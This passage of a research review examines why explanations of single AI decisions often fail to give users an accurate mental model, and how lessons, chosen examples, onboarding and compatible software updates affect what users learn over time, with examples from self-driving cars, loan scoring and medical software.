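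One explanation may also not be enough to change a firm belief. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports lessons from an explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Users quickly formed deeply entrenched mental models, and they needed consistent and compelling explanations to replace a wrong one.

### One event fits many rules

Even a user with no mistaken beliefs can draw the wrong lesson, because one event rarely reveals the rule behind it. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h on a wet road when it brakes, and the screen shows "Braked for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead". The message is true, but at least three rules fit it:

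- Rule A: brake for any pedestrian within 15 metres.
- Rule B: brake for any object within 15 metres on a wet road.
- Rule C: brake when the stopping distance exceeds the gap.

For Rule C, let the stopping distance in metres be $v^2/2a + 5$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second, $a$ is the braking strength (4 m/s² on a wet road and 8 on a dry one), and the last 5 metres are a safety margin. The rules agree about the event that the car explained and disagree about others:

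| Situation | Stopping distance | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 12 m ahead, wet road, 30 km/h (the explained event) | 14 m | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Pedestrian 12 m ahead, dry road, 30 km/h | 9 m | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on |
| Dustbin 12 m ahead, wet road, 15 km/h | 7 m | Drives on | Brakes | Drives on |
| Pedestrian 20 m ahead, dry road, 60 km/h | 22 m | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes |

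The situation in the last row could be dangerous. At 60 km/h the car needs about 17 metres to stop, even without the margin, but if it follows Rule A it starts braking only 15 metres from the pedestrian. A supervising driver who had assumed Rule C would wait for the car to brake when she should be braking herself.

Designers could remove some of the ambiguity by adding information that this message leaves out. "The car would not have braked on a dry road" rules out Rule A, and "Stopping distance 14 metres, gap 12 metres" points to Rule C. This is harder if the software is a large neural network, because there may be no short rule to state.

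The same ambiguity affects medical software. *Signal or noise?* examines heat maps for neural networks that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). If a map highlights the T-wave, a bump late in each heartbeat, the network may have responded to its height, its shape or the length of the interval that ends with it. A doctor's expectations for the next patient would depend on which of these she assumed. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but their heat maps had an average correlation of only 0.52, so what she learned from one network's maps might not apply after a software update.

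Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, put this problem into mathematical form:

1. Start with every model that the user considers possible.
2. Keep the models that give the known output for the explained case.
3. Of those, keep the models that would also have received the same explanation.
4. Take a random sample of other cases, and check whether the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of outputs on it than before step 3.

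An explanation is informative if it rules out some ways the model might behave. In the braking example, all three rules remain possible after step 3, so a passenger who had considered only those three learns nothing new from the message.

Günther and colleagues prove that several common kinds of explanation are uninformative when the user knows too little about the model. For example, SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and this is true of any finite number of them. But they become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

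These proofs cover data in tables, not images or text. They also concern what a user can safely conclude, but a passenger doesn't need that much certainty. She can reasonably assume that her car follows a simple rule rather than a bizarre one, and the proofs don't show how often such assumptions are wrong.

### True at one point and false at another

An explanation may also be correct near one case and wrong elsewhere. For example, the function $y = x^2$ has slope $2x$. The explanation "raising $x$ slightly lowers $y$" is therefore correct at $x = -1$, where the slope is −2, but wrong at $x = 1$, where the slope is +2.

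Suppose hospital software scores a patient's risk as $(T-37)^2$, where $T$ is her temperature in degrees Celsius. For a patient at 36°C, the software can truthfully report that her score would fall if she were slightly warmer. A nurse who applies this explanation to a patient at 38°C will wrongly expect slight warming to lower her score too, when it would raise it. He makes this mistake even though the explanation was faithful and he understood it.

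He could avoid the mistake if he knew how far the explanation held. Suppose the software also showed him that the slope never changes by more than 2 per degree. The slope is −2 at 36°C, so it can't become positive before 37°C. He would then know that warming lowers the score up to 37°C, but not what happens above that. Günther and colleagues prove that slopes become informative under limits of this kind, and suggest adding information about a model's stability to its explanations.

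### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attributions may not even show what happens close to the explained case. They asked whether a user who sees only one feature's attribution can tell how the output would respond if that feature changed a little. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise her score.

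Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

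A model with a single feature shows why the attribution can mislead. Its SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score:

| Model | Her score | Average score | Attribution to income | If her income rose slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | The score would rise |
| **2** | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | The score would fall |
| **3** | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | The score would rise |

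The attribution compares her with other applicants and doesn't show which way her own score would move if her application changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the explained case. They keep the model fixed near that case and change its outputs far away, which shifts the average used for comparison until the attribution takes whatever value they want.

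Therefore, no way of reading the attribution reliably beats guessing. Suppose a user has a method that correctly predicts a rise at least 80% of the time for every model whose score would rise. Then for some models whose score would fall, the user will wrongly predict a rise at least 80% of the time.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the explained case, and some of the cases used for the average lie outside that range.
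- The model could be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are, but linear models aren't, and for linear models most attribution methods work.
- The user knows nothing else about the model.
- A method of reading attributions counts as reliable only if it works for every model the user might face.

The last assumption is strong, because training might rarely produce the models that cause trouble. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions showed if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on tables, but every method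 was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they don't show that a heat map over larger regions is equally uninformative.

People do draw the conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results for patients' survival. Even a value of zero doesn't imply this in general.

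The theorem is not evidence against counterfactual explanations or written reasons. Bilodeau and colleagues examine the alternative of running the model many times on altered inputs. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect sensitivity to a feature more than 90% of the time without false alarms. A company could run these tests for its users, but a passenger couldn't run them herself.

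*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, attributions to separate features can't represent even some very simple functions, but attributions to groups of features can. Similarly, the Shapley value split the joint effect of the camera and lidar between them. The proof is compatible with the finding that SHAP is informative about shallow trees, because an explanation can rule out some behaviour and still fail to describe the function.

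### People ask about the surprising cases

People mostly ask for explanations after a surprise, so the decisions they hear about are not a representative sample of what a system does. For example, the car that brakes needlessly at 10 of 1,000 overpasses might do so each time because of a hard shadow, yet drive smoothly through 300 other hard shadows. A passenger who asks for an explanation after every needless stop would get ten explanations that all mention a shadow. She may well conclude that hard shadows make the car brake, although it brakes at only 10 of 310, or about 3%.

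Each explanation is true, and further explanations of the same kind would only make her more confident. She needs to hear about the shadows the car ignored, but she has no reason to ask about them.

The same problem can affect tests of explanations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether explanations generalise. Researchers take cases where a vision model behaved the same way, split them into two sets, and list the most frequent explanations in each. They then divide the number of explanations that appear on both lists by the number of different explanations across the two. If each list has five entries and three are the same, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. The ten needless stops would get a perfect score of 1, since "shadow" would be the only entry on both lists. The measure shows that the explanation holds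 across cases of braking, but it doesn't test whether the car brakes whenever there is a shadow.

The prediction experiments can't show how much this matters in ordinary use, because the researchers usually chose which decisions to explain. In real cars, the choice would depend more on which decisions surprised people.

### Understanding less than it seems

People may not notice that they have learned too little. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". People rated how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, and lowered their ratings after trying to explain them or use what they knew. The illusion is stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. One suspected cause is that people who can name a system's main parts assume they also know how the parts work together.

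SHAP explanations could easily produce this illusion, because they give each feature a number but don't show how the features interact. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with a random forest that used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, with red cells for features that raised the predicted risk and blue cells for those that lowered it. They could also load more requests and try invented ones.

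Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
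| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the prediction test, people with a moderator got 2.85 of 8 questions right on average, and people online got 2.66. Random guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, the online group thought they understood less than they had before seeing any explanation.

Only part of this is clear evidence of the illusion. In Rozenblit and Keil's account, having to explain something is enough to make people lower their ratings. That happened in the moderated group, but the small drop online was not statistically significant. People online lowered their ratings only after learning their scores, as anyone might after a low score. They also spent less than four minutes on average exploring the explanations, while the moderated group spent almost ten. Everyone saw explanations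 before taking the test, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped.

Six participants thought aloud while they worked, and their comments show how people try to build a general rule from single cases. Unusual cases guided most of their reasoning, and some found it hard to tell when to generalise from one. One rule they remembered, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, left out the effect of other features such as gender. Some also assumed that each feature always changes the risk in the same direction, so that having more dependents would always raise it or always lower it. When they found cases that broke this pattern, they called the AI illogical. The nurse made the same mistake, but these participants had the contrary cases in front of them.

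### Filling the gaps with human reasons

When an explanation leaves something out, people tend to fill the gap with what they know about other people. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt on its camera had made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it was going too fast when it reached a bump. Someone who hears this may assume that the car has a belief about the speed limit and a rule to obey it.

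Thinking of the car as a driver with a false belief is adequate for this accident, but it can mislead in other cases. A human driver who misread the sign might still slow down because the street was narrow and children were playing nearby. A passenger may expect the car to do the same, though nothing in the explanation supports this.

Jacovi and colleagues apply the same analysis to several types of explanation. Suppose an image classifier labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation is that it recognised whiskers. People will assume it recognised the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. It would then make the same mistake with other animals in long grass, and people who had accepted the explanation would not expect this. In another example, a classifier judges "Best Mexican I've ever had!" to be a positive review, and the explanation highlights part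 of the text. One reader may think "Mexican" matters as a nationality, and another as a type of food. They would disagree about whether changing it to "Indian" or to "fish" makes a difference.

These are thought experiments about how an explanation might mislead a reader. Jacovi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which both computer-science students and non-experts attributed human-like thinking to an AI system after reading its explanations, especially explanations in ordinary language. So a passenger may read more into the screen message "yielding to pedestrians" than into a highlighted crosswalk. She might assume the car understands what the pedestrians want, and expect it to wait for a man who hesitates at the kerb.

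For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a system that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it didn't show, they often made a plausible assumption without realising it. For example, one explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change with one feature, and participants took characteristics of the curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

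Giving users more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that first told users which conclusion an explanation couldn't support and why, then gave them an explanation that answered their question. In a test with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. This suggests that briefly stating what an explanation doesn't cover could prevent some errors, although the study didn't measure whether people predicted the system better.

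### When one explanation is enough

People nevertheless often learn general rules from single explanations. A child who burns her hand on a pan and hears that it had just been on the stove will be careful with other pans in other kitchens. Her one burn also fits countless rules, so the problems above do not always prevent people from generalizing.

The child succeeds because she and her parent share the relevant concepts, such as pans, stoves and heat. The explanation also implies that things stay hot after they have been on a stove, a rule that holds in every kitchen. People also share motives, so when someone explains her own behaviour, listeners can usually fill the gaps with human reasons. The same habit misleads them about machines. Even so, everyday explanations don't always carry over, as with the novices who saw no connection between a drying towel and an evaporating puddle.

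AI systems often don't share their users' concepts. Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022), in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, argue that language models represent language differently from people because they learn "the form and not the meaning". This description is disputed and is harder to accept for today's models than for those of 2022. But explanations can mislead even if a model only applies a word to different cases than its reader does. For example, the car that stopped beside a traffic cone reported "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was no vehicle there.

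A stated rule is easier to provide. Some explanation methods produce a rule that covers the explained case and others like it, and researchers judge such a rule by two numbers:

$$\text{coverage}=P(x\in R), \qquad \text{precision}=P\bigl(f(x)=f(x_0)\mid x\in R\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the set of cases that satisfy the rule, $f(x)$ is the system's output for a case $x$, and $x_0$ is the explained case. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recorded road situations satisfy a rule for braking, and the car brakes in 190 of them. The rule's coverage is 2% and its precision is 95%. A passenger who learns this rule can predict the car well in those 200 situations but learns nothing about the other 9,800.

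Designers can try to make the rules broader so that each applies to more cases. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) compares two methods that give a range for each feature, and measures how many other cases fall within all the ranges. Broader rules may be harder to state in a sentence.

A stated rule still doesn't help if people can't remember or apply it, as may have happened in the insulin experiment.

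AI systems differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions:

| What the user hears an explanation of | Does she share its concepts? | Does it follow a rule she could reuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi refusing a trip outside its service area | Yes, she can see the boundary on a map | Yes, the same boundary applies to every trip |
| A loan score from a linear model with a few features | Yes, such as income and debt | Yes, the weights are the same for everyone |
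| A loan score from a large random forest | Yes for each feature, less so for their combinations | Often only for similar applicants |
| A neural network's reading of a road scene | Uncertain, since what it detects may not match a word such as "shadow" | There may be no rule short enough to state |
| A chatbot's answer to a question | She knows the words, but the chatbot may apply them differently | Sometimes, but it may not follow the rule it states |

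The systems near the top are simple enough that a designer could explain all of their relevant behaviour in advance. This fits a conjecture by Günther and colleagues that a model can have useful explanations for every decision only if it is already simple. They proved one version of the conjecture. An explanation of one decision is least likely to help people predict a system's behaviour when the system is complex, which is when they most need help.

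Even a complex system can make some decisions by simple rules. A passenger whose robotaxi refuses an address outside its service area can predict that it will also refuse the house next door, even though she can't predict how its neural network will classify the next shadow. If the explanations identified which decisions follow a fixed rule, she would know which ones she could safely apply to other decisions.

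## What builds an accurate mental model over months of use?

A robotaxi company can show passengers its service area on a map before their first ride, but most of what an AI system does is harder to show visually. Researchers have therefore tried giving users lessons, choosing informative examples, and making the system's mistakes easier to learn.

### Fifteen minutes of instruction

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested lessons about AuPair, an internet radio service. A listener starts a station by naming an artist and then adjusts it, for example by telling it to prefer garage rock or never to play songs from the 1980s. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half also had a 15-minute lesson on how AuPair chooses songs, which covered how it uses descriptions of artists to find similar ones, where those descriptions come from, and which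 qualities, such as tempo, it measures in the audio files.

Everyone then used AuPair at home and answered the same six questions on the first and fifth days. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and offered four possible actions. To choose the best one, people had to predict how AuPair would respond. They also reported how many of the four they could rule out. Each answer scored +1 if correct or −1 if wrong, and this was multiplied by a confidence value from 1 to 4, so someone who got every question wrong with full confidence would score −24.

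People who had been taught how AuPair works scored significantly higher on both days, and neither group's score changed significantly in between. Five days of use therefore didn't teach the other group what they had missed, but their confidence in their own account of AuPair rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. The taught group's confidence went from 5.6 to 5.3, so the two groups ended up about equally confident, even though the untaught group understood the system much less well.

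The extra lesson didn't make AuPair feel more demanding to use, but it didn't make people significantly more satisfied with their playlists. A company that measures only satisfaction would therefore see little reason to offer it.

This is good evidence that people can learn how a system works in 15 minutes and remember it for five days, but weaker evidence that they could predict the system's behavior in situations the lesson didn't cover. Kulesza and colleagues wrote the lesson by going through everything a user could do and describing how AuPair would respond, and the questions were about the same kinds of action. AuPair gave no reasons for its choices during use, so the study doesn't show whether a lesson works better than explaining individual song choices.

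### Choosing which moments to show

A lesson like this requires that someone can describe the system. When an agent has learned its behaviour by trial and error, its developers may have no short description of it, but they can show what it does. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes software that picks out the most telling moments of an agent's behaviour.

The software uses the agent's own estimates of how much reward it can expect after each possible action. In a state $s$, with actions $a$ and estimates $Q(s,a)$, the importance is

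$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a self-driving car expects 50 points if it turns at this junction and 48 if it waits for the next one. The importance of this state is the difference, 2. If a pedestrian steps out and the car expects 50 points for braking and −500 for driving on, the importance is 550. The software runs the agent through many simulations, keeps the states with the highest importance, and shows a short clip around each. A second version also compares similar states with one another to avoid filling the summary with nearly identical clips.

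Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that had trained for different lengths of time to play a version of Pac-Man. Participants watched five clips of each of two agents, then chose which agent would play on their behalf, and they earned a bonus if they chose the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with clips of important moments as with clips of random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips of the first moments of play. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were about five times as high with the version that avoided similar clips as with random moments.

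The best agent took more risks early on, so people who saw only the opening moments often concluded that it would soon lose. A passenger who judges a robotaxi by her first few minutes in it could make a similar mistake.

Amir and Amir didn't test whether participants could predict what a player would do next, which is harder than choosing the better of two players. Participants' confidence didn't reliably follow their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose better after seeing important moments than after seeing random ones, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people can't tell what a short summary has left out.

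The method is better at revealing false alarms than dangers the agent has missed. If the car mistakes the shadow of an overpass for a solid object, it predicts a disaster unless it brakes, so the needless stop gets a high importance score and would probably appear in the summary. If it fails to detect a ladder in its lane, it predicts about the same reward whether or not it slows down. The moment therefore gets a low score and would probably be left out, even though the car is about to hit something. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the situations people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

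The summary can also include only what happened in the simulations. If the car brakes needlessly at one overpass in 100 and the simulations contain 50 overpasses, there is about a 60% chance ($0.99^{50}$) that it never brakes needlessly in them.

### Editing pictures to show where a model fails

Designers can also create examples instead of waiting for them to come up. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) used a model that answers questions about photographs. Their software removed part of a photograph, filled the gap with plausible background, and showed how the model answered the same question about the edited version. If the model still answers "tennis" after the racket is removed, the user learns something about what the answer depends on.

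In the first test, people predicted whether the answer would change when the software removed another part of the same picture. The researchers averaged accuracy over the two possible outcomes so that people couldn't score well by always making the same prediction. The average was 67% for people who had seen two edited pictures and 61% for those who had seen none.

The second test was harder. People saw the model's answer to a question about one picture, then predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly for a different picture. In between, most groups saw two further examples:

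| Examples people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% | 58% |
| Random pictures and questions | 78% | 46% | 62% |
| Edits to the parts that people considered most and least relevant | 73% | 54% | 64% |
| Edits to the parts that the model weighted most and least | 77% | 43% | 60% |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 86% | 44% | 65% |

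Alipour and colleagues conclude that real photographs and edits guided by people work better than random examples, but the average advantage was only about two points. Real photographs produced the best average because they made people better at recognising when the model would succeed, but they didn't help people foresee its failures (see the middle columns). Only the edits guided by people helped with failures, and even then people foresaw just over half of them.

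Those edits are hard to produce in large numbers because someone first has to mark which parts of each picture matter. The automatic version, which used the model's own weights, did slightly worse than random examples.

### Teaching people where a model errs

Users have to work out the lesson of these examples for themselves. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested how often they do so correctly. Participants were given questions about Wikipedia passages and could either answer each one themselves or let a simulated AI answer it. The questions covered 11 topics, such as soccer and music, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

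The teaching consisted of nine questions, which software had chosen to cover the AI's strengths and weaknesses. For each one, the participant:

1. answered the question or let the AI do it;
2. saw the correct answer and the AI's answer;
3. saw two more examples from around the limit of the lesson, one that it still covered and one that it didn't, along with typical words from the passages it covered;
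4. wrote down a rule for when to rely on the AI.

Most single-decision explanations don't show how far they apply, and the third step addresses this. Even so, only 25 of 50 people wrote accurate rules. Some rules were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at one particular group, such as musicians. In another group of participants, which saw twice as many examples with the important words marked by LIME, 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules.

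The researchers scored answers by how closely their words matched the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match. People who had written accurate rules averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the taught group. This may be partly because careful people are better at both writing rules and answering questions. Overall, the taught group scored 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6, but the comparison favoured the untaught group, who could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

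Half the participants failed to learn the simplest possible pattern of mistakes, and the mistakes of real systems are much less regular. The obvious remedy is to tell users the pattern. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this for software that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. They first recorded how 25 people did the task with and without the software's help. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar pictures in which people relied on the software when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it would have been right. A language model described each group, then revised its description after seeing similar pictures from outside the group. In a separate test on pictures of apples, this comparison changed the description from "fruit" to "apple".

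New users then studied ten such groups before judging 20 pictures with the software's help:

| Who judged the pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the software, no training | 77.2% |
| People with the software, after training | 82.6% |

Without training, people using the software did no better than people or the software alone. Training added a statistically significant 5.4 points, and people spent less time on each picture. When the training used groups found by another method, people scored 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than no training. But the gap between the two methods is small, so the study doesn't establish that the choice of groups made the difference.

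The same training had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. They got 75.0% right without the training and 74.4% with it. Without the model they got only 52.8% right, so they often had little choice but to trust it. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and that many of these described the answer as uncertain. The training may have had little to add because people could already tell from the explanations of single answers when to be careful.

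### A general rule first, then the exceptions

An accurate explanation helps people only if they can remember it. One approach is to teach a simple version first and refine it later, as physics teachers do when they start with Newton's laws and leave relativity for later. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) applied this idea in *Incremental XAI* to software that estimates house prices. They explained its estimates with one rule for ordinary houses and a short list of changes to that rule for large ones (at least 2,500 square feet of living area).

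For an ordinary house, each thousand square feet adds \$95,000 to the estimate. For a large house, it adds \$120,000 more, making \$215,000. The living area of a 2,000-square-foot house therefore contributes 2 × \$95,000, or \$190,000, and that of a 3,000-square-foot house contributes 3 × \$215,000, or \$645,000. The explanation treats bathrooms, age and a quality grade in the same way, and adds a fixed adjustment. In general, the explained price is

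$$\tilde{y}=\sum_r (w_r + s\,\Delta w_r)\,x_r$$

where $x_r$ is a feature of the house, $w_r$ the ordinary amount per unit, $\Delta w_r$ the change for large houses, and $s$ is 1 for a large house and 0 otherwise. To find these numbers, the researchers minimised

$$\sum_k(\tilde{y}_k-\hat{y}_k)^2+\lambda\sum_r|\Delta w_r|$$

over the houses $k$ in their data, where $\hat{y}_k$ is the software's own estimate. The second term penalises every change from the ordinary rule. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer exceptions to remember but makes the explanation less accurate.

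They compared this with three alternatives, including LIME:

| Explanation | What a user has to learn | Average gap between the explanation and the software's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all houses | One set of numbers | \$68,000 |
| Two separate rules | Two sets | \$49,000 |
| A rule with exceptions | One set and some changes | \$54,000 |
| LIME, a new rule for each house | A new set every time | \$32,000 |

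In the main experiment, 160 people each saw one type of explanation for 30 houses. For each house, they first guessed the software's estimate without help, then guessed again with the explanation, and then saw the answer. In their guesses without help, people who had been learning the single rule were wrong by \$270,000 on average, compared with about \$173,000 for the other three groups.

This result complicates the case for whole-system explanations. People learned least from the one explanation that applied the same numbers to every house, presumably because it was the least accurate. People who had seen LIME's explanations of individual houses predicted the software's estimates for new houses about as well overall as those who had learned a rule with exceptions. Bo and colleagues write that LIME users couldn't carry their understanding over to new cases, but their results support this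 only for large houses, where the guesses of the groups with two rules or with exceptions were about \$105,000 closer to the software's estimates than the LIME group's. Everyone also saw the software's actual estimate after each guess, so the LIME group had 30 chances to learn from the answers.

There is less evidence that a rule with exceptions is easier to remember. People who had learned such a rule recalled the fixed adjustment much better than those who had seen the single rule or LIME, but recall of most other numbers didn't differ significantly. They predicted faster than people who had learned two separate rules, but didn't recall the adjustment significantly better.

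The method demands a lot from users. The study took a typical participant 96 minutes, and 336 people failed the screening questions, more than twice as many as passed. Even so, the average error of \$173,000 was nearly 30% of the average house price.

### Making the mistakes easier to learn

Designers can also change the system instead of the explanation. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people learn to recognise when an AI is wrong. An AI called Marvin judges whether boxes of various colours, shapes and sizes are defective. For each box, the player can accept Marvin's answer or have the box checked. Accepting earns the player 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses them 16 if it is wrong, while checking earns nothing.

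Marvin is right 80% of the time. A player who accepts every answer gains 4 cents when Marvin is right and loses 16 when Marvin is wrong, so she averages 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per box, the same as a player who has everything checked. A player can make money only by learning which boxes Marvin gets wrong. The true answers are random, so she can't learn to judge the boxes herself.

The researchers call the line between the boxes Marvin gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They found that players learned it more easily when it involved fewer features and when Marvin's mistakes were consistent. Consistency helps because a player who sees Marvin get one blue square right can rule out the pattern that it fails on blue squares, and look for another. If its mistakes are partly random, Marvin may get that one right and still fail on most blue squares, so the player needs to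 see many more boxes to find the pattern.

A car that always hands over control in heavy rain may therefore be easier to use safely than one that copes with most rainstorms, even if the second car is wrong less often. The game supports this idea but doesn't test it in a car, where a driver might see only one failure a year rather than dozens in an hour.

### What months of driving teach

Nearly all these tests took place within one session. AuPair's test was the exception at five days, which is still short compared with the years people keep a car.

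In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published a study of drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the one ahead. Fifty-one people drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. They all used the same system, but each of three groups had read a different description of it. The first description was correct, the second left out the situations the system couldn't handle, and the third included problems that never occurred.

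With experience, the mental models of the two groups given false information moved towards that of the group given the correct description. But trust and acceptance fell steadily among drivers whose description had left out the problems, whereas trust grew among those who had known about them from the start. So a manufacturer that hides its system's limits from drivers may not gain their trust.

Most worryingly, problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. That was an improvement when the problem didn't exist, but drivers can't distinguish an invented problem from a real one that happens rarely. Suppose a commuter passes ten overpasses a week and her car brakes dangerously at one in 1,000. On average, she will drive for about two years before it happens, and every trip until then will give her more reason to think the warning in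 the manual was wrong.

Later research on real cars found much the same pattern as with AuPair, over a period 36 times as long. In 2022, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and the University of Iowa reported on people who had recently bought cars with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding improved over six months but remained worse than that of people who had received brief, thorough training. A small group were highly confident but seriously mistaken, believing, for example, that the system would react to construction cones and other stationary objects.

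Drivers learn well from things that happen often. In a study the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2024, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month. Between them they received thousands of reminders to pay attention, and they quickly learned to respond before the reminders became more insistent. But knowing when a reminder will come does little to help a driver predict when the car will fail to detect a lorry.

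In 2020, the institute and MIT's AgeLab reported that drivers using a system that steers within the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. A driver who looks away more sees less of what the car does, so she has fewer chances to correct her mental model.

Instruction and experience therefore seem to suit different parts of a mental model. Experience takes no extra effort and teaches a driver well how the car usually behaves, but it can't teach her about a failure she hasn't met, and it may make her forget what she once knew about that failure. A lesson can cover the failure, but one lesson on the day she collects the car probably isn't enough. Repeating the warning shortly before it matters, for example on the first foggy morning of the winter, would take seconds. None of these studies tested such reminders, so it isn't known how often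 drivers would need them or how soon they would start to ignore them.

### When an update changes the mistakes

A software update can also make months of experience misleading. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has used software for a year to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but whose remaining errors are among the elderly. The doctor's decisions may get worse even though the software is more accurate overall.

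To measure this risk, the researchers use a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

Take 100 boxes from the game and a player who knows exactly which 80 Marvin gets right. An update raises that number to 85, in one of two ways:

| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
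|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes Marvin gets right | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Of the original 80, still right | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Compatibility score | – | 1 | 0.81 |
| Earnings with the player's old expectations | \$3.20 | \$3.20 | \$0.20 |
| Earnings once she has relearned Marvin's mistakes | \$3.20 | \$3.40 | \$3.40 |

After the incompatible update, she accepts 15 wrong answers at 16 cents each, which cancels nearly everything she earns from the other 65. Once she has relearned, she earns only 20 cents more per 100 boxes than she did with the old version, so it could take her a long time to recover her losses.

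The experiment had a similar result. Halfway through 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. They did better than before if the update introduced no new kinds of mistake. If it did, they earned less than players who had kept the old version.

Ordinary retraining can easily produce incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second version was always better overall, but its compatibility score, the share of the first version's correct predictions that it also got right, ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40.

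Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an added penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. The first improvements in compatibility reduce accuracy only a little, but full compatibility can reduce it a lot. A doctor with a settled way of working might accept a slightly less accurate system if it doesn't surprise her.

Language models change too, often without the user doing anything. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the earlier version was right 84% of the time and the later one 51%, which is close to chance. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple adapted the idea of compatibility to language models and reduced by up to 40% the number of answers that went from right to wrong after an update.

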